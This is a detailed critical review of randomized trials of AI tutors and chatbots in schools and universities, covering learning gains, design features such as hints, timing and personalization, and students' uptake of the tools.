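Walker and colleagues cite nine papers that found immediate gains and four that found none. That count makes the evidence look too favorable, because in one of the nine, both groups had the same AI tutor and only the order of the practice problems differed, so the trial can't show whether students would have learned less without AI. The four papers without gains are also weak evidence, because they had between 50 and 124 participants and could easily have missed a useful effect. Walker and colleagues write that these four cover both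 K-12 and higher education, but their table lists only university students and people with a biology major. The main disappointing result from schools comes from the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, in which an AI tutor produced no significant overall gain on a test a week later.

### Learning a new subject with a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes ran the most careful test of an ordinary chatbot as a study aid, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their computer. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Everyone then took a five-question test without resources. About a week later, they were given a surprise ten-question test and a surprise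 essay, again without resources.

On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 SD. A week later, the average without AI was 50.0%, and the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. Each gain was a little over a third of one question. About a third of the students with access never opened the chatbot, so those who did probably gained more, around 10 points on the first test.

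Both results have a weakness. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and excluding the students who admitted to this reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the gain there is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 15.

The results for the unaided essays are also encouraging but uncertain. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher overall, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 12. Walker and colleagues report that the unaided writing improved in style, clarity and relevance but not in overall quality. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the clear improvements are in style and use of evidence, and the result for overall quality is almost as strong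 as the delayed test result that the reviewers count as a gain. The reviewers cite the July version, so the analysis may have changed since.

Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which is close to the measured gain.

Contractor and Reyes also had an assistant read the chat records and sort the users by what they asked ChatGPT to do. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group compared with students who had no AI.

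| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First test | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the subject | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Explaining and writing | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Writing the essay | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The six or seven students who chose to use ChatGPT mainly to write for them submitted by far the best essays, but their advantage disappeared when they had to write alone. Walker and colleagues rely on this "exploratory analysis" when they contrast the two uses of AI. With so few students, the group's negative scores a week later could easily be due to chance.

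Students who used ChatGPT both for explanations and to write part of the essay did about as well a week later as those who had asked only for explanations. If the pattern is real, getting explanations may matter more than avoiding AI-written text.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a longer experiment in which 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, taught themselves how large language models work. They had to study at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could consult textbooks, YouTube, online articles and classmates, but no language model.

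On the final exam, the ChatGPT group earned an average of 56% of the points and the other group 48%. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and it remained significant after adjustment for grades and earlier test scores. It is still hard to interpret:

- Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine out of the other, and the analysis covers only those who finished. Anand and Idan think this favored the ChatGPT group. If the least motivated students were the ones who left, it would have done the opposite.
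- Students could bring one page of notes to the exam. Those with ChatGPT could have had it write the page.
- The subject was language models, so nine hours with ChatGPT gave students direct experience of what they were studying. They would have no such advantage in history or biology.

Gains from ChatGPT were larger among students who were good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking its answers, a skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most. It is unclear how Anand and Idan measured this competence, because they list it among the things that students rated in a survey but later write that they inferred it from students' performance.

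They also gave some of the beginners who had ChatGPT a list of topics to study in a set order. These students scored 45%, against 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT without the list. Beginners who had to study an extra hour a day scored 37%. Walker and colleagues call the improvement from the list significant in their main text but marginal in their table. The table is right, because the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

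### AI in lessons and courses

Unlike the students at Middlebury and Texas A&M, who worked without a teacher, students in Sierra Leone used AI in lessons that teachers planned and led. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in 48 math classes in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools. The researchers asked half of the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks. This mode of Google's Gemini chatbot mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups attended the same one-day training, and an outside organization wrote and scored the tests.

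Of the 1,763 students enrolled, 1,423 took the tests both before and after. After adjustment for starting scores, those in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead of the others, a gain that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The range is wide because the study randomly assigned only 48 classes, and students in the same class tend to get similar scores. The Gemini classes also happened to start behind the others, and without the adjustment the estimate is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant.

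Google & Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress. They assume that students in low- and middle-income countries usually gain about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, so the conversion doesn't apply where students progress faster.

The whole gain came from grade 8, where the Gemini classes finished about 0.35 SD ahead. In grade 7 they finished 0.08 SD behind. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that small loss may not be real, but there is no sign that grade 7 students benefited.

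In this trial, AI widened the gap between strong and weak math students. The estimated gain was about 0.45 SD for students who started one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 SD for those who started one standard deviation below it.

The chat records suggest that students learned to use the tool as intended. The share of messages aimed at getting solutions fell from a quarter in the first week to 1% in the last week of November. Over the whole trial, Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. Another Gemini model classified the messages, so these figures depend on how well it judged what students wanted.

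*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* (Kao, Grant and Woltering, 2025) describes a much smaller trial, in which 90 tenth graders at a Taiwanese high school were divided into three groups. One group did science activities in which students build arguments from evidence and comment on each other's work. Another did such activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which responds with questions and feedback. The third did no such activities. The ChatGPT group improved more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, but not significantly in the ability to plan and monitor their own learning.

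This is one of the few trials that compare AI with another active way of learning. But with about 30 students per group, it could detect only large differences, and trials this small tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

The largest trial had the opposite problem, with many students but a very small intervention. In *Who Benefits from LLM-Generated Learning Support Messages?*, Ozturk, Aher and colleagues (2026) studied 28,833 undergraduates in an online economics course in Turkey. Throughout the semester, some received personal messages in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, commented on their results, encouraged them and suggested how to study. According to Walker and colleagues, midterm scores rose modestly, but final exam scores did not significantly.

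The trial was large enough to detect a gain, but the messages led more students to take the final exam. If the extra students were weaker than average, they would have lowered their group's average score and could have hidden a gain among the rest.

### American middle and high schools

The two studies of Coursemojo by Schechter and colleagues are the only ones in this group that used American state exams. Coursemojo questions sixth graders about what they read in English class, helps them with their writing and gives feedback. Walker and colleagues summarize the results:

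- **Tennessee**, 2,045 students at 12 schools: Coursemojo users scored about eight points higher on the state English test than students who had ordinary lessons. They also did better on two other assessments.
- **Texas**, 2,771 students at 13 schools: users scored 10.5 points higher on the state reading and language test and were more likely to pass. On MAP, a test that many American schools use to track progress during the year, there was no significant difference.

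The two states score their exams on different scales, so the gain in Texas isn't necessarily larger than the one in Tennessee.

State exams are a demanding test for a product like Coursemojo, especially since its developers don't write the questions. The Texas results are still puzzling, because if Coursemojo made students better readers in general, their MAP scores should have risen too. The program may have helped mainly with the skills the state exam tests, or the schools that used it may have prepared harder for that exam. The MAP comparison may also have been too imprecise to detect a small gain.

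Neither study assigned schools or students at random. In Tennessee, students who used Coursemojo more often had higher scores, but diligent students do more of whatever their teachers assign and would probably have scored higher anyway.

Heldreth and colleagues randomly assigned 58 American high school students to study neuroscience with either a digital textbook or Google's Learn Your Way, which adapts textbook material to the student and adds quizzes, feedback and prompts to review. The students who used Learn Your Way scored higher immediately afterward and again three to seven days later.

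The quizzes alone might explain this. Recalling facts is one of the desirable difficulties, and printed questions in a textbook require it too. To find out what the AI added, researchers would have to quiz the textbook group as well.

### What the comparison groups did

Beating a plain textbook is easier than beating a good lesson. The studies also differ in how much else changed along with the AI.

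| Study | What students without AI did | What differed besides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Searched the web and read for the same 35 minutes | Very little |
| Anand and Idan | Studied with any other resource for at least nine hours | More of them dropped out |
| Google & Fab AI | Had ordinary math lessons | Computers or tablets, pair work and a set lesson structure |
| Kao and colleagues | Commented on each other's arguments, or had no special activity | Little, compared with the students who commented on each other's work |
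| Ozturk and colleagues | Used the standard course materials | Regular contact and encouragement |
| Schechter and colleagues | Had ordinary English lessons | Possibly the schools themselves |
| Heldreth and colleagues | Read a digital textbook | Quizzes, feedback and review |

In Sierra Leone, the Gemini classes also had devices that students were excited to use and someone on site to fix them. Google & Fab AI accept that the trial tested the chatbot as part of a wider approach, and they call the teachers' role essential. A school that bought only the software should not expect the same gain. Similarly, some of the effect in the online economics course may have come from receiving regular messages of any kind. Comparing the AI's messages with standard reminders would show whether the personal advice mattered.

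In older trials from the March review, the results depended heavily on what AI was compared with. According to the summaries by Walker and colleagues, German university students who studied economics with a chatbot did better than those who had only a textbook. In England, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, although students liked the chatbot better than note-taking and thought it helped them more. In a trial with 165 British students, AI did about as well as human tutors, but a human tutor reviewed each of its messages.

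An average over many trials is of limited use to a school. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments, in subjects ranging from math and coding to medicine, in which students took the final test without AI. They found an average gain of 0.19 SD. A teacher whose students already take notes and answer questions can't learn from this average what AI would add.

### Why earlier trials found losses

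The high school students in Turkey did worse on exams after practicing with a plain chatbot, while the undergraduates at Middlebury and in Texas did better on tests after studying with one. Walker and colleagues suggest the students used it differently, and the chat records support this. In Turkey, students often just asked for the answer. At Middlebury, 56% of the students with access asked for explanations, and 29% asked for a draft.

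Contractor and Reyes explain the difference with a simple mathematical model. A student divides effort between research and writing. Both add to what the student knows, and writing also produces the essay. AI can change this in two ways:

- As a tutor, it makes each minute of research more productive, so the student learns more and has a reason to do more research.
- As a writer, it produces an essay whose quality no longer depends on the student's own work. The student then has less reason to put effort into either activity, and learns less.

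Whether students gain or lose overall depends on which effect is larger. The model fits the Middlebury results, but the researchers built it partly to explain them, so the fit is not independent confirmation.

Better evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly steered some students toward using the same AI tool for learning. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, including the Turkish trial with its hint-giving tutor, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In the fifth, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise, the result that fits the theory least well. Getting students to copy less may not be enough if they don't put the effort into something more useful.

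The tasks also differed. The Turkish students were practicing math problems, so they could finish an exercise by copying the answer. The Middlebury students were learning about an unfamiliar subject, so even an essay that ChatGPT wrote could teach them something if they read it. None of these trials gave both kinds of task to the same students, so the effect of the task remains untested.

Time is another possible reason. Contractor and Reyes limited everyone to 35 minutes, and most students used all of it. The Texas students had to spend a minimum amount of time each day. At home, students can use AI to finish sooner. In Barcaui's study in Brazil, students with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on their presentation, while those without it reported 5.8 hours. The students with ChatGPT remembered less 45 days later. Stromberg, Lei and Wu's study of Chinese secondary students also fits this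 explanation. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss from AI in that study occurred mainly among the students who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who took as long as other students scored the same.

A chatbot could therefore help students learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less, if they study for fewer hours. Shorter study time can't explain the Turkish result, since those sessions had a fixed length. But it is a good reason not to assume that the gains at Middlebury would also appear in ordinary homework.

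Rewards may also have mattered. In Texas, students who scored in the top tenth on the final exam won $150, and work done along the way earned nothing extra. In Turkey, practice scores counted toward students' grades, which gave them a reason to copy. But the Middlebury students also had a reason to let AI do the writing, since both good essays and correct test answers earned them tickets in a $100 lottery. Rewards can be only part of the explanation, and none of these trials varied them.

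Student ability doesn't clearly explain the difference either. The Middlebury group had an average college grade of 3.68 out of 4, and in Sierra Leone the best math students gained most. But in Texas, students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low ones.

Finally, the AI improved between the trials. The Turkish students had GPT-4, which made many mistakes. Students at Middlebury had its successor GPT-4o, and those in Sierra Leone had Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3.0 Pro. A more accurate model gives better explanations, but it also makes copying more tempting. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give similar groups of students an older and a newer model for the same task.

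## Which features of an AI tool change how much students learn?

In March, Fesler and colleagues concluded that AI tools built for teaching can be more effective than general-purpose chatbots, but Walker and colleagues no longer find this true in general. In one of the newer trials, adding study prompts to a chatbot made no significant difference, and in another, students who got hints before answers learned less than those who got answers at once. The most convincing gain came from software that chose each student's next practice problem. Images helped in one trial. The evidence on planning aids and delayed help is weak or contradictory.

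### Hints first or answers at once

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, taught 199 American college students how to combine words and pictures in lessons. They recruited the students, whose average age was 32, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The students worked through 13 tasks, and GPT-5 commented on every answer.

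One group immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation. The other group first got encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer and explanation only if they continued to struggle. Both groups took the same 20-point test before and after. Adjusted for starting scores, the final average was 11.24 points for students who saw answers immediately and 10.40 for those who got hints first, a statistically significant difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

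Students in the hint group felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. Both groups spent about half an hour on the tasks. Cao and colleagues suspect that some students hurried past the hints to reach the answer. The hint group submitted three or more answers on an average of 2.1 tasks, compared with 1.5 in the other group, and students who did so more often tended to score lower. But they may have needed more tries because they found the tasks hard. In the researchers' analysis, the feelings and behavior they measured account for none of the overall gap.

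A simpler possibility is that the hint group read fewer explanations. Students in the other group got one every time, even when they had answered correctly. In the hint group, those who were right the first time got praise and advice on further study instead.

Walker and colleagues liken the immediate answers to those of a general-purpose chatbot. The resemblance is limited because students in both groups had to submit their own answer before the AI responded, so they couldn't paste in a question and copy the result, as many students did in the Turkish math trial. Both groups used educational tools, so the study doesn't show how either tool would do against an ordinary chatbot.

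Fütterer and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. According to Walker and colleagues, 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 used the chatbot to study physics or English. One version encouraged them to think about why the material was useful, another suggested ways to study it, and the third worked like standard ChatGPT. Neither set of prompts significantly improved students' knowledge, interest, effort or use of study strategies. Students who got the study suggestions found the material less relevant.

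If the students were split evenly, each version had about 80 users. A difference in knowledge would then have to exceed roughly 0.3 SD to be statistically significant, so the prompts could have had a useful effect that the trial didn't detect. This is the only new trial here that compares an educational tool with a standard chatbot. It gives good reason to doubt that an added teaching feature will help, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of tool are equally good.

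### Does the quality of the guidance explain the results?

Walker and colleagues suggest that what the guidance contains may matter more than the type of tool. In Turkey, the tutor that outperformed a plain chatbot drew on teachers' advice and withheld answers. In the American trial, AI wrote the hints and eventually revealed the answer. In the German trial, the extra prompts added no information about physics or English.

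Some of the evidence fits this explanation. General study advice had little effect in Germany, and the American students who read more explanations learned more. In the older experiment in Belgium and Spain, students also did better when a chatbot showed its reasoning than when it gave only the solution.

The Turkish result fits less well. Copying was the more likely cause of the loss there, so withholding answers probably helped more than the teachers' material did. The tutor group also did no better on the exam than students who had only textbooks. *CauProphet* (2026), a paper about an AI system for analyzing experiments, reports the same result from a new analysis of the data.

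Withholding answers therefore seems to have helped in Turkey, while the American students did better when they saw answers right away. One possible reason is that the American students always had to try first, so the answer gave them feedback on their own attempt. In Turkey, students could get an answer from the plain chatbot before doing any math. This explanation is also a guess made after seeing the results, and the trials differed in many other ways, including the students' ages and the subject.

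*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a paper on learning to write mathematical proofs, proposes a fairly simple trial to test directly how a tool's features affect learning. One group would use a chatbot that gives answers, another would use one that gives only hints, and a third would get feedback on proofs they had attempted. All three would use the same AI model and course content as far as possible, and would later solve problems without AI.

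More evidence for involving teachers appeared in November, when *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported a benefit from tools that instructors designed. The tools differed in how they handled answers. For example, one practice tutor withheld final answers, while a problem generator revealed worked solutions on request. The overall benefit therefore doesn't show whether withholding or revealing answers is better.

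### Choosing the next problem

Most AI tutors respond only when a student asks something. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, who led a large trial in Taiwan, told The Hechinger Report that this limits their value because "students usually don't know what they don't know." Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested software that selects what each student should practice next (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

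The trial ran during a five-month Python programming course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was designed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

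Programs that adapt to students are much older than ChatGPT. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses right and wrong answers to estimate whether a student has learned a skill. It works poorly for programming. A first attempt at a program usually fails, often because of a typing error, so the method would estimate that hardly any students had learned the skill.

Chung and colleagues used more of what students did:

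1. The software begins with many possible descriptions of a student. Each combines a starting level, the highest level the student could reach through practice, and a speed of learning. Data from an earlier group of students help to set how likely each description is.
2. As the student works, a language model estimates how many serious attempts a problem took and rates the student's conversation with the chatbot. Asking what a variable means is a better sign than asking for the answer. Changes that affect what the code does also say more about progress than changes to its spacing.
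3. The software then updates the probability of each description.
4. It simulates many possible series of problems, finds the series that should lead to the best performance, and gives the student the first problem in it. After that problem, it repeats the process.

The update in the third step follows a simple rule:

new weight = old weight × probability of what the student just did, if the description is right

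Suppose the software initially assigns equal probability to a student being a quick or a slow learner. The student then needs several serious attempts at a problem, which would happen 10% of the time for a quick learner and 40% of the time for a slow one. The weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for quick and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for slow. The software's estimate is now four times as high for a slow learner as for a quick one, so it will tend to plan for a slow learner.

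Students with personalized practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI than students who practiced in a fixed order. Chung and colleagues say this could equal six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That conversion is hard to interpret for a Python course because there is no normal year of progress in Python to compare it with.

The evidence for the 0.15 SD result itself is fairly strong. The researchers assigned students individually, wrote down their main plans in advance and hired outside graders. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or did a version of the program that wasn't comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

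According to Walker and colleagues, beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained most. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, AI helped the strongest math students most. The Taiwanese students with personalized practice were also more engaged, which may explain their higher scores better than the number or difficulty of the problems they solved. But the researchers did not assign engagement at random, so this explanation is less certain than the gain in scores.

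The trial also does not show how much the language model contributed. Chung and colleagues used computer simulations to argue that chats and code edits help the software choose better problems, but they did not give a third group of students a simpler program that used only right and wrong answers. Schools that already use adaptive software, such as ALEKS, might therefore gain less than 0.15 SD from switching.

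In the Tennessee trial, an AI tutor helped students on practiced material only if they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

### Adding images

*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) tested whether a chatbot teaches better when it shows pictures. The 124 participants, all with a biology major, studied meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Walker and colleagues call them undergraduates in their main text, but they were adults recruited through Prolific, and some may have already graduated or left college without a degree.

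Everyone first watched a 15-minute video on meiosis and then studied for 15 to 25 minutes with one of three tools. All three drew on the same biology textbook:

- A chatbot that answered with text and pictures from the book
- The same chatbot without pictures, but with links to the relevant pages
- A search tool that highlighted relevant passages and figures in the book

On a ten-question test right afterward, students averaged 7.24 with the picture chatbot, 6.55 with the chatbot without pictures, and 6.77 with textbook search. The picture chatbot's lead over the other chatbot was statistically significant, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Its lead over textbook search was smaller, and chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in nine.

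The pictures are the most likely reason for the first gap, since the two chatbots were otherwise the same. But seven of the ten test questions involved visual material, which gave an advantage to students who had just seen the textbook's diagrams. Pictures might help little in less visual subjects. *Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (2025), an earlier trial of the system, found that pictures made people more engaged but did not significantly change how well they solved problems.

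The comparison with textbook search is more useful for deciding whether a chatbot is worth having. People found both chatbots easier and more engaging than search, but those with the text-only chatbot scored slightly lower than those who used search. The search group edited their notes more often, an average of about 11 times compared with 7 in each chatbot group. Note-taking had worked better than a chatbot in the English trial from the March review, so it may have helped the search group here too.

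Taneja and colleagues removed 18 people for doing too little during the study session. If more people lost interest with one tool than with the others, removing them would have made that tool look better than it was. The trial also had no group that stopped after the video, so it can't show how much people learned from any of the tools.

### Planning before writing code

Programming teachers often ask students to describe a solution in words before they write any code. In *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) added tracing, in which students took an example input and worked out by hand how each step of their plan would change the values in the program.

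Twenty students planned a solution to the same problem, half of them with tracing. In both groups, GPT-4o pointed out the first faulty step in a plan and explained the error but not how to fix it. The students then had ten minutes to write the program without AI.

Students who had traced their plans wrote programs that passed an average of 60.9 out of 178 automatic checks, compared with 79.0 for the other group. Results varied so much within each group that the gap would have to be around 70 checks to be statistically significant, so the difference of 18 is almost no evidence of whether tracing helps or hurts.

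Tracing led to plans that had fewer steps and more often explained the purpose of a step. Jain and colleagues had hoped that the extra detail would also help the AI find mistakes, but it identified the first faulty step in 74% of plans with tracing and 80% of those without, which is not a significant difference. Students found tracing useful when they were unsure of their solution but tedious otherwise. Those who had traced their plans were less confident about solving similar problems in the future, perhaps because tracing had exposed more of their mistakes.

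Walker and colleagues contrast this trial with the one in Texas, where beginners did better with a list of topics to study in order. That improvement was also not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence yet that either aid works.

### When should students get help?

Many teachers want students to struggle with a problem before they ask AI for help. Researchers call this struggle productive failure when it prepares students to learn from a later explanation. The idea is plausible, but studies have delayed AI help in different ways and had conflicting results.

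*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) studied 105 university students in Spain who read three short texts on social media and self-image and answered questions about them. Some students always had a chatbot and some never did. For the rest, software unlocked the chatbot based on measures such as how long a student had spent and how many wrong answers they had given. The researchers had trained the software on simulated students, rewarding it for giving access after a struggle and penalizing it for giving access too early.

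The students then played a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, and took a nine-question test without AI. The researchers later dropped one faulty question, leaving a maximum score of 8. Students with timed access averaged 5.11, those who always had the chatbot 4.03, and those who never had it 5.25. Students with timed access scored significantly higher than those with constant access, by 0.59 SD, but no higher than those without the chatbot.

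The students with timed access may have learned more because they used AI less, rather than because of when they used it. They made an average of 2.5 requests each, compared with 11.3 in the group with constant access. In the timed group, 43% of students never used the chatbot, either because the software didn't unlock it or because they chose not to. To test the timing itself, researchers would have to give another group the same amount of help earlier.

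The researchers also told students to use the chatbot in any way they found helpful, such as by copying and pasting the questions. Walker and colleagues list this trial among studies of AI for learning support, but for some students it was closer to AI for producing work. That would explain why students with constant access scored 1.2 points lower than those with no AI.

Another weakness is that Rotter and colleagues put everyone who attended a session in the same group, and there were only nine sessions. Their statistical tests assume that students were assigned individually, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Some students with timed access said they were tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to unlock the chatbot, so the system might be less effective once students know how it works.

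Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler delay in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*. In a graduate data science course at the University of Michigan in 2023, 97 students wrote hints to help another student correct faulty code. One group worked without AI, and another could see a hint by GPT-4 whenever they liked. A third group had to write their own hint before seeing GPT-4's, and then revised theirs.

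Students who saw the AI's hint after writing their own produced better hints than students without AI and were better at finding mistakes in the code. But they did twice the writing, and in the first week they typically spent 28 minutes on the task, compared with 11 or 12 in the other groups.

Better hints did not clearly lead to more learning. On the final ten-point test, students who had worked without AI averaged 5.70, those with AI on demand 4.75, and those with delayed AI 5.67, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only 62 students took the test, as a misprint in the syllabus led some to think it was optional. Singh and colleagues analyzed 55 of them, including just 15 in the delayed group. The gap between delayed and on-demand help would have needed to exceed about 1.2 points to be significant, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from delaying help.

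Rai and colleagues compared an AI tutor that stepped in when students seemed to be struggling with one that waited until they asked for help. According to Walker and colleagues, the students were 90 beginning programmers at an American university, and both versions of the tutor gave hints in the form of questions. Neither group improved significantly more than the other in reasoning about problems and turning their ideas into code. With about 45 students in each group, only a difference of more than roughly 0.4 standard deviations would have been clear.

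The best evidence against a general rule of delaying help comes from a trial in the March review, with 334 German university students. Walker and colleagues report that students who could use a chatbot throughout a 25-minute economics session did better than those who had to wait ten minutes for it. Ten minutes is a long wait in such a short session, and the students who waited may have run out of time to use the explanations. Rotter and colleagues cite a later experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which the effect of early or late access depended on how much time people had.

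Delaying comments on finished work is a separate matter, and two trials of that in the November review also had conflicting results.

### Comparing the features

The table shows the new trials together. Apart from the programs that students wrote in the planning trial, the results are from tests.

| Feature | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Cao and colleagues | Hints before answers, or answers at once | 10.40 and 11.24 out of 20; significant |
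| Study prompts | Fütterer and colleagues | Chatbot with prompts, or standard ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Order of practice | Chung and colleagues | Personalized order, or fixed order | 0.15 SD higher with personalized order |
| Images | Taneja and colleagues | Chatbot with images, text-only chatbot, or textbook search | 7.24, 6.55 and 6.77 out of 10; only the first two differ significantly |
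| Planning aid | Jain and colleagues | Plan with tracing, or plan alone | 60.9 and 79.0 out of 178 checks; not significant |
| Timed access | Rotter and colleagues | Timed, constant, or no access | 5.11, 4.03 and 5.25 out of 8; timed access significantly better than constant |
| Own attempt first | Singh and colleagues | AI after an attempt, AI on demand, or no AI | 5.67, 4.75 and 5.70 out of 10; not significant |
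| Who starts | Rai and colleagues | Tutor steps in, or waits for a request | No significant difference |

These effect sizes don't show which feature is best. Images and timed access each made a difference of about 0.6 SD on short quizzes that people took soon after a single session. Personalized practice made a difference of 0.15 SD on an exam at the end of a five-month course, and an effect on that kind of exam is harder to achieve and matters more to a school.

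In the Spanish and Michigan trials, as in the Turkish one, students with restricted AI scored about the same as students without it, and those with free access scored lowest, although the differences in the Michigan course could be due to chance. In the German economics trial, however, students with unrestricted access did best and those with no AI did worst. Restrictions may therefore protect students from the harm of copying, but they can also keep students from help that would have taught them something. Only two of the eight new trials, the German one on study prompts and the Taiwanese one on the order of practice, involved school students, and neither took place in the United States.

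## Do students use AI tutors when schools provide them?

Students don't always use AI tutors when schools provide them. In one recent pair of trials, nearly half of the elementary students never opened an AI reading tutor, even though time was set aside for it. In another trial, middle school students practiced math regularly but seldom asked the AI for help. The Tennessee trial in the November review avoided this problem by having the tutor appear after each student's first mistake, but students showed little sign of extra learning a week later.

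### A reading tutor that many children never opened

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human encouragement gets children to use an AI reading program more. All the students had the program, and the researchers randomly chose some to work with a human tutor as well. The tutors met with groups of two to five students to check in with them, keep them on task and fix technical problems, but did not teach reading.

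The researchers ran one trial in after-school programs, with staff as tutors, and the other during the school day, with middle school students as tutors. Students in both were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The program's developer says benefits typically begin at about 30 minutes of use a week.

| | After school, grades 1–5 | During school, grades 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 174 | 181 |
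| Ever used the program, without a tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average use without a tutor | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a tutor | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Difference in reading scores with a tutor | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

Tutors increased use even though they spent about half of each session talking with the students. The extra minute in the after-school trial isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, but students with tutors there also read 71% more stories, a statistically significant difference. Neither difference in reading scores is significant.

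The summary of the paper gives two to five minutes a week as the average for students who used the program, but the figures include students who never opened it. Without those students, the averages would be about 3.6 and 9.8 minutes a week, still far below the recommended 30. Most of the shortfall came from weeks without any use. In weeks when students logged on, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 during school.

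These trials can't show whether the program teaches reading, because both groups had the program and the tutors added only about 22 and 98 minutes of use over several months. Robinson told the education news site Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*). The paper is not among the 52 in the review, although Loeb is an author of both. The reviewers may have left it out because it tests human encouragement rather than AI.

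### Students who practiced but rarely asked for help

Students did log on in the two-year Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low. At 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the researchers randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in math would use Khan Academy, with Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Similar students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other math software.

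Students in the chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, but few made much use of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor was available beside each problem and was set up to give hints and ask questions without revealing answers. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

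The researchers sorted the messages by type:

- 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation.
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 13% were minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer.
- 9% had nothing to do with the work, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

Khanmigo's questions often call for short answers, so students' short answers don't necessarily show low effort. But students seldom asked about something they didn't understand.

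Students in the chosen grades still gained about 0.06 SD more in math over a school year than the others, a result just short of statistical significance. In the second year the gain was 0.08 SD and significant. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier research found similar gains per hour from Khan Academy without AI. Their own trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so they can't rule out that the AI contributed something.

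### A tutor that appears after a mistake

For the trial in the November review, Oreopoulos and colleagues used the same school district but a different tutor. They built NUMI, a math practice program, for the study. All 6,997 students watched a short video and then worked on problems for one class period in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each student to practice with or without the AI tutor, and separately randomized whether the student had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

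Without AI, students who made a mistake saw a worked solution. With AI, the tutor took them through the solution one step at a time after their first mistake, asking a question at each step. After later mistakes, this guided version alternated with the ordinary worked solution. Students could also ask for help with the first step, request an explanation of any step or type a question. The tutor never gave the final answer.

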